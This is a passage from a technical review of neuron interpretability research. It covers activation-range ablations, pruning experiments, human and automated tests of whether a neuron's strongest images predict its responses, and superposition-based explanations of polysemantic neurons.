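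Oikarinen and Weng also tried replacing a neuron's activation with a value based on its label. For each image, a separate model trained on pictures and captions estimated the probability that the labelled concept was present. They rescaled this estimate to fit the neuron's activations and passed it to the rest of ResNet-50. A label would score 1 if the loss on every image stayed the same, and 0 if it did no better than using the neuron's average activation.

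Labels from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, which describe only a neuron's strongest activations, scored between 0.014 and 0.022 on average in the last stage, so they are not enough to reproduce what the neuron does for the network. Leaving out weaker activations can't be the whole reason for the low scores, because labels that Oikarinen and Weng fitted to the full range of activations, as weighted sums of several concepts, still scored only 0.07.

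### Removing part of a neuron's range

A more specific test than setting a whole neuron to zero leaves the peak alone and removes only the activations in some other range.

In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in each of their five ranges, one range at a time, and counted how many of the network's predictions changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking the usual top 0.5% changed 12.9%. They concluded that the network uses the full spectrum of activations in its decisions.

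The percentages are similar even though the lower ranges contain many more activations, so each strong activation must affect predictions more than each weak one. Masking a middle range also creates odd activation maps, in which a value of 5 drops to zero while a neighbouring 3 is unchanged, and some of the changed predictions may be due to spoofing. La Rosa and colleagues don't state how many neurons they masked at once, which makes it hard to compare their percentages with results for single neurons.

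Nearly all of the lowest activation ranges in ResNet-18 had received only default labels. If masking such a range still changes almost a tenth of predictions, an effect on the output doesn't prove that the range represents a concept.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* removed activation ranges tied to particular concepts in language models that sort texts into categories. For each neuron, the researchers defined a category's range as all values within 2.5 standard deviations of the neuron's mean activation on texts from that category. They then selected the 30–50% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that were most active for the category, and set each one to zero only when its value fell inside the range.

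With 14 categories of encyclopedia article, removing whole neurons from GPT-2 lowered accuracy on the target category by 81 percentage points and on the others by 15. Removing only the activation range lowered accuracy on the target by 78 points and on the others by 1.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model, both methods lowered accuracy on the target by 99 points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 91 points when whole neurons were removed and by 66 when only the range was removed.

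The design almost guarantees similar damage to the target category. Nearly all activations on a text from that category fall inside its range, so the two interventions do nearly the same thing. The other categories are more informative. The model does better on them when activations outside the range are kept, so those activations must contribute something. This isn't only a side effect of setting activations to zero. When the researchers replaced them with the neuron's average instead, removing whole neurons from Llama raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 7.4 to 8.8 points, while removing only the range raised it by less than 0.7.

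Still, a category's range can lie anywhere on a neuron's scale, so this experiment doesn't test weak activations in particular. The ranges also overlap, which helps explain why Llama lost so much accuracy on the categories the researchers were trying to spare.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) used stricter controls in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They studied language models that use a smooth function instead of the ReLU, which turns a negative sum into a small negative number rather than zero. The Llama model they used has SiLU, which never goes below about −0.28. In each layer, they picked a small share of neurons whose values departed most from a bell curve, then set these neurons' negative sums to zero and left the positive ones unchanged.

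Treating 2% of neurons this way doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and treating 5% doubled that of Qwen3 8B. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. To find a control that disrupted the model as much overall, Kong and colleagues removed the negative values of the neurons whose values were closest to a bell curve. In Llama, it took about 40% of these to match the damage from 1% of the selected neurons.

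Accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply only when Kong and colleagues altered the selected 1% of neurons. On eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, Llama's average error rose by about 4 percentage points when they altered these neurons and by about 11 in the control. The negative values of the selected neurons therefore matter for grammar in particular, and a label based on the highest activations would miss this.

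These neurons are exceptional, though. Altering random neurons had a weak effect, which suggests that a typical neuron's negative values matter much less. In a ResNet, the ReLU removes negative values. Vision transformers usually use a smooth function called GELU instead, so their negative values could matter in the same way, but Kong and colleagues tested only language models.

### Keeping only the most active neurons

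Other researchers have tested how well a network works when many of its weak activations are discarded at once. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) discarded them to help a network recognise when an image is unlike those it was trained on. For each image, they took the 2,048 values that ResNet-50 computes just before its final classification, kept the largest ones, and set the rest to zero.

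Removing the weakest 90% of activations lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.1% to 75.0%. With 99% removed, which leaves about 20 values per image, accuracy was still 65.0%. An earlier method called ReAct instead caps the strongest activations at a fixed limit. This lowered accuracy to 73.8%, about twice the drop from removing the weakest 90%.

Accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when the network's top prediction becomes right or wrong. Deleting the weakest values could lower the network's confidence on many images without changing its answers. Still, the neurons most active for an image evidently carry most of the information ResNet-50 needs to name the object in it.

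In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) went further with language models, keeping only the 32 to 128 most active neurons in each feed-forward layer for each token (a word or part of a word). They ranked activations by absolute value, so strongly negative ones could be kept too. One of their models, Gemma 3 4B, has 10,240 neurons in each such layer.

This alone moved the model's predictions far from the original ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction, a single matrix that adjusts the combined output of the remaining neurons in the same way for every token. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original than when transcoders replaced the layers. A transcoder is a separately trained substitute for a layer. It uses a few active features from a large learned set, though many of these features are near copies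 of single neurons.

The transcoders were still better at reproducing each layer's exact output. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that part of what transcoders learn to reproduce does not affect the model's behaviour. Weak activations may likewise change a layer's output in ways that hardly affect the final prediction.

The experiment doesn't show that weak activations are useless, because it compares the pruned model with transcoders as well as with the intact model. The correction may also make up for some of what is missing. It can undo a constant shift caused by removing thousands of small values, and partly reconstruct what the discarded neurons would have contributed from the ones that remain. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't study weak activations, but they suspect from informal checks that these could be just as interpretable as strong ones.

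### Ranking images or ranking neurons

Top Impact ranks images for one neuron, and in the last stage of ResNet-50 the top 10% of images account for only 39% of a neuron's impact. Djurisic and colleagues instead rank neurons within one image, so their finding that the same network can lose 90% of its last-layer values and hardly get worse does not contradict this. Shabalin and Piotrowski also rank neurons, but within one token.

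An activation can be weak compared with the same neuron's activations on other images but strong compared with other neurons' activations on the same image. For example, a neuron whose maximum is 9 might reach only 2 on a photograph of a kitchen. If most other neurons stay below 1 on that photograph, this neuron is still among the most active and is kept in the pruning. A label based on the images where it reaches 9 may have nothing to do with kitchens.

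Keeping a tenth of the neurons for each image means keeping the average neuron for a tenth of the images. In ImageNet's validation set, that is 5,000 images, 50 times the 100 used to produce a CLIP-Dissect label. So even if all the discarded activations were useless, a label that describes only the neuron's strongest activations would leave most of the kept ones unexplained.

The experiments also differ in how much they remove at once. Oikarinen and Weng removed one neuron at a time and added up the sizes of the effects. Djurisic and colleagues removed most of a layer together, and some of the discarded values would have pushed the network towards the right answer and others away from it. Thousands of small effects can therefore add up to a large total in the first experiment and mostly cancel out in the second.

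The language-model result is more favourable to labels that describe only a neuron's strongest activations. If 64 of Gemma's 10,240 neurons are kept for each token, the average neuron is kept on about 0.6% of tokens. This is close to the top 0.5% of activations that Network Dissection tries to explain in a vision model. ResNet-50 doesn't tolerate such severe pruning as well, at least without a trained correction. It lost 11 percentage points of accuracy when Djurisic and colleagues kept 1% of the activation values.

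## Can people predict a neuron's response from its strongest images?

A label based on a neuron's strongest activations would be more useful if it also helped people predict how the neuron responds to other images. Researchers can test this without writing labels by showing people the images that activate a neuron most and asking them to predict its response to new ones.

### Choosing between two images

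*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that later studies build on. Participants see nine reference images that activate a neuron very strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the neuron more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

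The neurons came from GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A neuron's response to an image was the average of its activation map. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to produce extreme activations. Without references, their accuracy was close to 50%.

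A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave similar results, with no significant difference between people who knew about convolutional networks and people who didn't. People who saw a single strongly activating photograph as a reference were right 73% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones.

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how helpful a neuron's strongest images could be at best, so they made the test as easy as possible. They warned that the results might not hold for less extreme test images. They also looked at individual neurons and found that the difficult ones often had reference images that varied widely or shared no feature that matched a human concept. Participants often picked the right image anyway, and the researchers said they didn't know how.

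### Nine models compared

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same test to find out whether larger models are easier to understand. This was plausible because a larger model has more neurons, so it has less need to store several features in the same one. Models trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's.

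The nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million images, while two CLIP models had trained on 400 million captioned images. For the main comparison, the team drew 84 neurons from each model. They picked a layer at random and then a neuron within it, so that the wide layers near the end wouldn't dominate the sample.

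More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses, covering 767 neurons. About 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks, which excluded people who answered implausibly fast or missed obvious trick questions. Thirty people judged each neuron.

With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse on neurons from ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on those from GoogLeNet. Neurons were no easier to predict in models that were larger, trained on more data, or more accurate on ImageNet.

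The 80% figure applies to a tiny part of each neuron's range. The team drew reference images from each neuron's 180 strongest images and strongly activating test images from the next 20. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so these test images were all in the top 0.02%.

### Less extreme test images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then repeated the test for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, using less extreme test images. The reference images stayed the same, but the strongly activating test image now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations, and the weakly activating one came from a higher percentile than before.

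Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further as the images became less extreme. With synthetic references, it fell close to chance. Nearly every neuron became harder to predict, and a high score on the easy test was a poor predictor of how much a neuron's score would drop.

An image at the 99th percentile still activates a neuron more strongly than 99 out of 100 images do. Oikarinen and Weng found that such images, and those below them, account for far more of a ResNet-50 neuron's total impact than the very strongest images do. People who have seen only a neuron's strongest and weakest images are therefore much worse at predicting its response to the images that account for most of its impact.

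This doesn't prove that the neuron responds to a different concept at lower activations. It might respond to the same concept, but one too rare to appear in the test images. A neuron that detected a single ImageNet class perfectly would run out of matching images well above the 99th percentile, as in the check on CLIP-Dissect's labels. Below that point, even a person who knew exactly what the neuron detected would have to guess.

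The two test images also produce more similar activations in the harder versions. If one produces an activation of 0.4 and the other 0.1, a person may see no relevant difference between them, even if the neuron responds to windmills at every strength.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a neuron's highest activations formed a separate cluster, the reference images might reflect one kind of behaviour and the test images another. They found no such cluster in the activation histograms, which had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. They therefore expected the neuron to behave similarly at the 95th percentile and at the very top.

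That argument has two weaknesses. The histograms show 15 neurons from GoogLeNet, while the harder tests used two ResNets. More importantly, a histogram shows how often each activation value occurs but not which images produce it. A neuron could respond strongly to windmills and more weakly to closets, as La Rosa and colleagues' neuron 368 seems to, and still have a smooth histogram.

An experiment could separate these explanations by taking the reference images from the same range as the test images. If people did well with references from around the 95th percentile, the neuron must respond to something recognisable there that its strongest images don't show. If they still did badly, there may be no pattern at that strength for a person to learn.

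### Replacing people with a similarity score

Testing neurons with human participants is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel spent around $12,000 on their study and estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000. A year later, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

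For each test image *q*, the method calculates its average similarity *s* to the strongly activating references, E⁺, and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones, E⁻:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then compares the strongly activating test image, q⁺, with the weakly activating one, q⁻:

p = σ( α × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is a constant the researchers set using a small share of the human results. If the two differences are equal, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The average of p over 20 pairs of test images is the neuron's Machine Interpretability Score.

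Across the neurons that people had judged in 2023, the automated score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. The researchers estimated that even a perfect method would reach only about 0.82, because thirty answers give only a rough estimate of how predictable a neuron is. If people's true accuracy for a neuron is 80%, chance alone will often move the measured figure by about seven points.

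The researchers also tested the score on neurons nobody had judged before. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 new participants took the test, their accuracy was close to these predictions.

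The automated score let the team examine more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. The models had similar average scores, between about 0.80 and 0.91, but scores varied widely within models. The best neurons scored around 0.95 in almost every model, and most of the difference between models came from their worst neurons.

In the models with the widest spread, the scores formed two groups, and the lower group was only slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. For neurons in the lower group, seeing the strongest and weakest images hardly helps people predict the response, even when the test images are nearly as extreme. A model's average score can hide these neurons. If three quarters of the neurons scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.5, the average would still be 0.8.

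In 2023, the team found that higher ImageNet accuracy did not make neurons more predictable when people used photographs as references. In the larger sample of 835 models, more accurate models tended to have less predictable neurons, with a correlation of about −0.5. These models differ in many other ways too, so accuracy itself may not be the cause.

The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained a single network, a ResNet-50. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces many of them with complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

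The score was already above chance before training. The extreme images for these untrained neurons depended strongly on colour, which is easy to match. Similarly, when La Rosa and colleagues labelled untrained networks, they got combinations of common colours. People can therefore score above chance on the forced-choice test even when a neuron has not learned any concept.

### Getting the answer by elimination

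A person can choose the right test image by noticing either that it resembles the strongly activating references or that the other test image resembles the weakly activating ones. In the second case, they can answer correctly without knowing what activates the neuron.

The automated score gives equal credit when the strongly activating test image is more similar to the strong references and when the other test image is more similar to the weak ones. Suppose the strongly activating image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other image has a similarity of 0.3 to both. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.3 and Δ(q⁻) is 0. Now suppose the strongly activating image has a similarity of 0.3 to both sets, while the other image has a similarity of 0.3 to the strong references and 0.6 to the weak ones. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0 and Δ(q⁻) is −0.3. The gap between the two Δ values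 is 0.3 in both cases, so the score is the same.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much elimination helps people. For two of the models from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000) and kept the weakly activating references. If people needed the strong references to solve the task, their accuracy should have dropped to 50%.

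Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials with 62 participants, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, over 1,840 trials with 46 participants. Both results are significantly above chance, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Elimination therefore seems to help more with one model than with the other, so the original scores are a poor basis for comparing the two models.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
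|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with strongly activating references | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with middle-ranked references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

On the original scores, ResNet-50 is ahead of ViT-B/32 by three points. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline from its score, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead by about three points. But subtraction favours the model with the lower baseline, because ViT-B/32 could gain up to 46.4 points over its baseline and ResNet-50 only 40. As a share of the possible improvement, the two models are practically tied. The baseline control is therefore good evidence against ranking ResNet-50 higher, but only weak evidence that ViT-B/32 should rank higher.

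Subtracting a baseline is a common way to measure how much an explanation helps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The result depends on what people see in the baseline condition. Borowski and colleagues' participants were close to chance when they saw no references, so subtracting that baseline would not have revealed the problem. Colin and colleagues removed only the strongly activating images, which is a better control for measuring what those images contribute.

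Middle-ranked images may still contain clues to what a neuron prefers. If its activation rises gradually from dark pictures to bright ones, the middle-ranked images will be brighter than the lowest-ranked, and a person could infer that the neuron prefers even brighter ones. Some of the ten points above chance for ResNet-50 could come from such inferences.

Knowing which images a neuron responds to least also tells us something about the neuron, but it doesn't justify naming the neuron after its strongest images. Zimmermann and colleagues included neurons from convolution and normalisation layers, whose values can be negative. Where a ReLU comes next, it sets those negative values to zero, so a person might answer correctly by recognising the images with the most negative values even though those values never reach the following layer.

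Elimination complicates the results for less extreme images too. In the harder tests, the weakly activating test image was also less extreme, so it probably resembled the weak references less. People may have lost some accuracy because they could no longer rule that image out, and not only because the strong references stopped helping. Colin and colleagues measured their baselines with the most extreme test images, so those baselines can't correct the results of the harder tests.

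### Telling images apart without naming a concept

Even without elimination, a correct choice would show only that a person can tell two images apart. If a neuron responds to feathers, its strongest photographs will mostly show birds, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel point out, and will also contain beaks, claws, leaves and sky. If one test image shows a bird and the other a truck, someone who thinks the neuron detects beaks and someone who thinks it detects sky will both choose correctly, so both could score 100% while being wrong about what the neuron detects.

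The test has the same difficulty with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If the references for a neuron show both cats and cars, a person can match a new photograph of a car to the cars and ignore the cats. The neuron gets a high score even though no single concept describes it, so a high score is not evidence that a neuron is monosemantic.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because the references might share a property that people can't easily see. DreamSim can't show whether they do, because its training makes its similarity scores close to human judgments. The test measures how well people can recognise a neuron's preferences from these images, and a different kind of explanation might make the same neuron easier to predict.

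Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two other tasks and tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In one task, people see a new image and click where they think the feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. Neither task includes a second image that they could rule out. Someone who thought a feature for feathers responded to sky would click on the wrong part of a bird photograph and describe the feature incorrectly.

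## Why would a neuron respond to different concepts at different strengths?

A neuron's activation is a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, so anything in an image that changes those numbers can change the activation by a little or a lot. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on windmills and weakly active on closets. It may combine two unrelated features with unequal weights, so it needs two labels. Or it may respond to a single property that windmills have more of than closets, such as thin parallel slats, so it needs one better label. Weak activations can also come from whatever stands next to the windmill, or from the way researchers enlarge the activation map, and those may not need a label.

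### Two features in one weighted sum

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature that a network represents as a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons. If feature *i* has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the layer's values before any ReLU are

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Each feature activates a neuron in proportion to the neuron's entry in that feature's direction. If the entry is 0.9 in the windmill direction and 0.5 in the closet direction, a windmill feature with a value of 10 raises the neuron's activation to 9, and a closet feature with the same value raises it to 5. The response to the closet is weaker because the closet direction lies mostly along other neurons, not because the closet is less visible in its picture.

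In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Some of the features' directions must then overlap, because a layer can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as neurons. For instance, five features in two neurons can form a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. If one neuron lies along the first feature, its entries for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If each feature has a strength of 10 when it is present, the neuron reaches 10 for the first feature, 3.1 for two others and −8.1 for the remaining two, which a ReLU would turn into zero. The neuron's top images would all show the first feature's concept, even though it also responds weakly to two others.

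### Why a network would share its neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks in which the pentagon arose without anyone designing it. The inputs were lists of artificial features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and some features counted more towards the loss than others. The network had to compress the list *x* into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

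h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network had two hidden numbers in which to store five features. When every feature was always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

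Rare features can share a neuron because they are seldom present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its evidence, works through the smallest case, two features and one neuron. Each feature is present with probability *p* and has the value 1 when present. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an average squared error of *p*. Storing one as +1 and the other as −1 fails only when both are present and cancel out, which gives an error of 2*p*². If each feature is present 1% of the time, sharing the neuron reduces the error fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.0002.

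The hidden layer in these networks had no activation function, so nothing pushed features to line up with individual neurons. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron responded to only one, but as they became rarer, more neurons responded to several. Many of these neurons had one "primary" feature with a large weight and "secondary" features with smaller ones. The highest activations of such a neuron would come almost entirely from its primary feature, and its lower activations from a mixture. La Rosa and colleagues later found a very similar pattern in ResNet-18, although Elhage and colleagues had compared their results only to language models, and called the comparison only suggestive.

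They also showed how unequal weights can be useful. In one small network, a neuron multiplied one feature by 2 and another by −½. The next layer multiplied the neuron's output by ½ to compute the answer for the first feature and by 2 to compute the answer for the second. When only the second feature is present, at −1, the neuron outputs 0.5. The second answer is then 1, which is correct, and only 0.25 leaks into the first. When only the first feature is present, at 1, the neuron outputs 2 and the first answer is correct, but 4 leaks into the second, and another neuron has to cancel it. An activation of 0.5 is therefore this neuron's normal response to a feature that is fully present, and the next layer amplifies it.

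### Capacity as a budget

Whether a feature gets a direction to itself depends on how much it matters. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The numerator depends on the length of the feature's direction, and the denominator adds up its squared overlaps with all directions, including its own. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of neurons, and no arrangement can exceed that total.

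Scherlis and colleagues calculated the best way to divide a limited number of dimensions among features in a simple network that squares its neurons' values. The network gives a feature its own dimension if the feature's importance is above some cutoff λ, ignores it if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1), and makes it share dimensions with other features in between. Here *k* is the kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare extreme values. For a normal distribution *k* is 3, so the two cutoffs are equal and no features share. A feature that is absent 99% of the time and normally distributed otherwise has a kurtosis of 300, so the network represents it as long as its importance is above about λ/150.

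A network that has to tell dog breeds apart might use a whole dimension for floppy ears and represent many less useful features in shared dimensions. But Scherlis and colleagues point out that rotating all the feature directions together leaves every feature's capacity unchanged. Capacity can therefore explain why features share dimensions, but not which neuron responds to which feature or how strongly. Only Elhage and colleagues' ReLU network supports the prediction that a neuron's strongest responses are to one concept and its moderate responses are to a mix.

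### Mixed neurons without a shortage

A neuron can respond to two features at different strengths even in a layer with as many neurons as features. For example, two neurons could represent two features along the perpendicular directions (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), which are rotated 30° from the neurons' axes. The second neuron's activation is then 5 when the first feature alone has the value 10, and 8.7 when the second feature alone does. This isn't superposition, because the directions are still perpendicular and rotating them back would give each feature its own neuron.

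*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this the main explanation of polysemantic neurons. It describes two such neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. One was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and the other on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Rotation is a weaker explanation for these neurons than for some others, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with neurons during training. Nothing comparable happens to the list of numbers that a transformer passes from block to block, so features there could lie at any angle to the coordinates.

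Features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed with theory and experiments that this happens even when there are plenty of neurons. A network starts with random weights, so each neuron is slightly correlated with some features by luck, and training strengthens these correlations. If one neuron is the best starting point for two features, it may end up representing both. Noise in the neurons can help preserve this arrangement, as can regularisation, which penalises certain weights or activations during training.

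Such collisions should be common. Any two features have a 1 in *m* chance of starting out best matched to the same one of *m* neurons. With 512 features there are 130,816 pairs, so about 256 pairs would collide at the start if there were 512 neurons, and about 32 if there were 4,096. Training can separate some of these pairs, especially if the two features often appear together, because a shared neuron then causes frequent errors.

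However, chance does not fully explain why a neuron would respond to different concepts at different strengths. In the simplest models of chance collisions, the colliding features get weights of similar size and opposite sign, so one raises the neuron's value and the other lowers it. That would better explain a neuron with different concepts at its lowest and highest values than one with different concepts at its middle and highest values.

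### Why the top images are a poor sample

Whatever causes a neuron to respond to two concepts, the rarer one can dominate its top images. Imagine a neuron with these responses:

| | Share of images | Mean activation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.1% | 10 | 2 |
| Concept B | 2% | 5 | 2 |
| Background | 97.9% | 0 | 1.5 |

Assume that each group's activations follow a normal distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an image with activation *x* shows concept A:

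P(A | x) = p_A g_A(x) / [p_A g_A(x) + p_B g_B(x) + p₀ g₀(x)]

Here *p* is a group's share of the images, *g* is the height of its bell curve at *x*, and 0 stands for the background. At an activation of 12, the product of *p* and *g* is 0.000121 for A, 0.000009 for B and practically zero for the background, so the image shows A with a probability of about 93%. At an activation of 5, the product is 0.000009 for A, 0.00399 for B and 0.00101 for the background, so the probability is about 80% for B, 20% for the background and 0.2% for A.

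In a dataset of 50,000 images, this neuron would produce roughly the following mix:

| Images | Concept A | Concept B | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Top 100 | 41 | 59 | 0 |
| Top 250 (0.5%) | 48 | 202 | 0 |
| Activation between 4 and 6 | 1 | 383 | 186 |

A person who looks at the top 15 images would name the neuron after A, while someone who looks at the top 0.5% would see mostly B. Calculated over whole images, the IoU between the top 250 images and those containing either concept is 0.19, because A accounts for few of the top 250 and B has many other images that the neuron ranks lower.

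This happens only if A is both rarer than B and activates the neuron more strongly. If A were just as rare but activated the neuron no more strongly than B, it would make up about 5% of the images of the two concepts at every activation strength, and the top images would mostly show B. If A were as common as B, it would become the more likely of the two above an activation of 7.5, halfway between their means. Because A is twenty times rarer, it becomes more likely only above 9.9.

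The example also weakens the argument by Zimmermann and colleagues that smooth histograms suggest neurons behave similarly at every strength. The imaginary neuron's histogram has a single peak near zero and falls steadily from there, even though three separate groups produce it.

The two concepts overlap too much for any boundary to separate them cleanly. Real neurons seem to have the same problem. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), which examines neurons that respond to words and parts of words, describes categories that spread across several segments of a neuron's activation range. The segments became more uniform at higher activations, though, as they do for the imaginary neuron above 9.9, where A increasingly outweighs B.

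### One theme with several labels

A neuron that computes only one thing can also be given different labels at different activation strengths. Elhage and colleagues note that a weighted sum works like a template, so the neuron fires more the better an input matches its weights. Suppose a neuron adds up evidence for a tower, rotating blades and open sky, with a weight of 3 for each. A windmill on a hill has all three and brings the activation to 9. A lighthouse lacks the blades and brings it to 6, and an empty sky brings it to 3. A search of each activation range would return "windmill", "lighthouse" and "sky", although the neuron doesn't represent any of them separately.

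CLIP's Trump neuron, which responds more weakly to Trump's associates, seems to be a case of this, as does the ResNet-18 neuron that responds to streets in increasingly specific surroundings. Mu and Andreas's "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" neuron is another reason for caution, because it may be responding to vertical rails in all three.

Tests on language models suggest that researchers can easily overcount features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores for polysemanticity to inputs containing words with several meanings. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, both inputs contained the same word form, so the neuron may have been responding to the word rather than to two concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one category. In GPT-2, more than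 60% of these most active neurons overlapped between two categories of film reviews. But a neuron that simply responded to talk about films would count as polysemantic by this measure.

In ResNet-18, giving each neuron more labels also inflates the count of polysemantic neurons. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of neurons to be polysemantic over the full activation range, whereas Mu and Andreas found 31% using only the highest activations. A neuron with five labels, one per range, has five chances to include an unrelated concept. If each range independently had a 31% chance of doing so, 84% of neurons would count as polysemantic, even if the middle ranges were no more mixed than the highest. The ranges aren't independent, so this is only a rough check, but the rise from 31% to 85% is only weak evidence that neurons store extra features at lower strengths.

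Related labels don't rule out superposition either. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks by Prieto and others that learned similar directions for features that often occur together, because each feature then helped to reconstruct the other. A neuron aligned with one of those features would also respond fairly strongly to the others. Its labels would seem to share one theme, even though the layer stored several overlapping features.

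### The area around the object

The weaker activations that La Rosa and colleagues found around objects come at least partly from enlarging the activation map. The size of this effect is easy to calculate.

The seven by seven cells in the last layer of a ResNet-18 have centres 32 pixels apart on an image 224 pixels wide. Suppose one cell away from the edge has the value 9 and all the others are zero. At a point *a* pixels to the side of that cell's centre and *b* pixels above or below it, bilinear interpolation gives

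9 × (1 − a/32) × (1 − b/32)

About 260 pixels then have values above 6, and about 970 have values between 3 and 6, although the neuron itself produced only 9 and 0. If the windmill fills the inner area and the sky fills the rest, the middle range will seem to match "sky".

Neighbouring cells can also have intermediate values of their own. Each cell takes in an area of the image much larger than 32 pixels, so a cell beside the windmill still covers part of it and may respond weakly. Or the neuron may respond to the sky itself, because sky helped the network recognise windmills during training. La Rosa and colleagues mention the same difficulty with planes, where it is hard to tell from matching whether a neuron responds to planes in general or only to planes in the sky.

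Averaging a whole map into one number causes a related problem. If a nearby windmill fills 20 of the 49 cells with the value 9, the average is 3.7. If a distant one fills four cells, the average is 0.7. The second image ranks much lower, even though the neuron responded equally strongly to both windmills. Because that image shows mostly fields, someone labelling the lower range from whole images might well call it "farmland".

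### Tests in trained vision models

Elhage and colleagues compared their results from toy models with what researchers knew about real networks. In InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons. Superposition would explain this, because floppy ears are rarer than edges, and rarer features share neurons more readily. But features in later layers are also more complex, so people may find them harder to recognise as single features.

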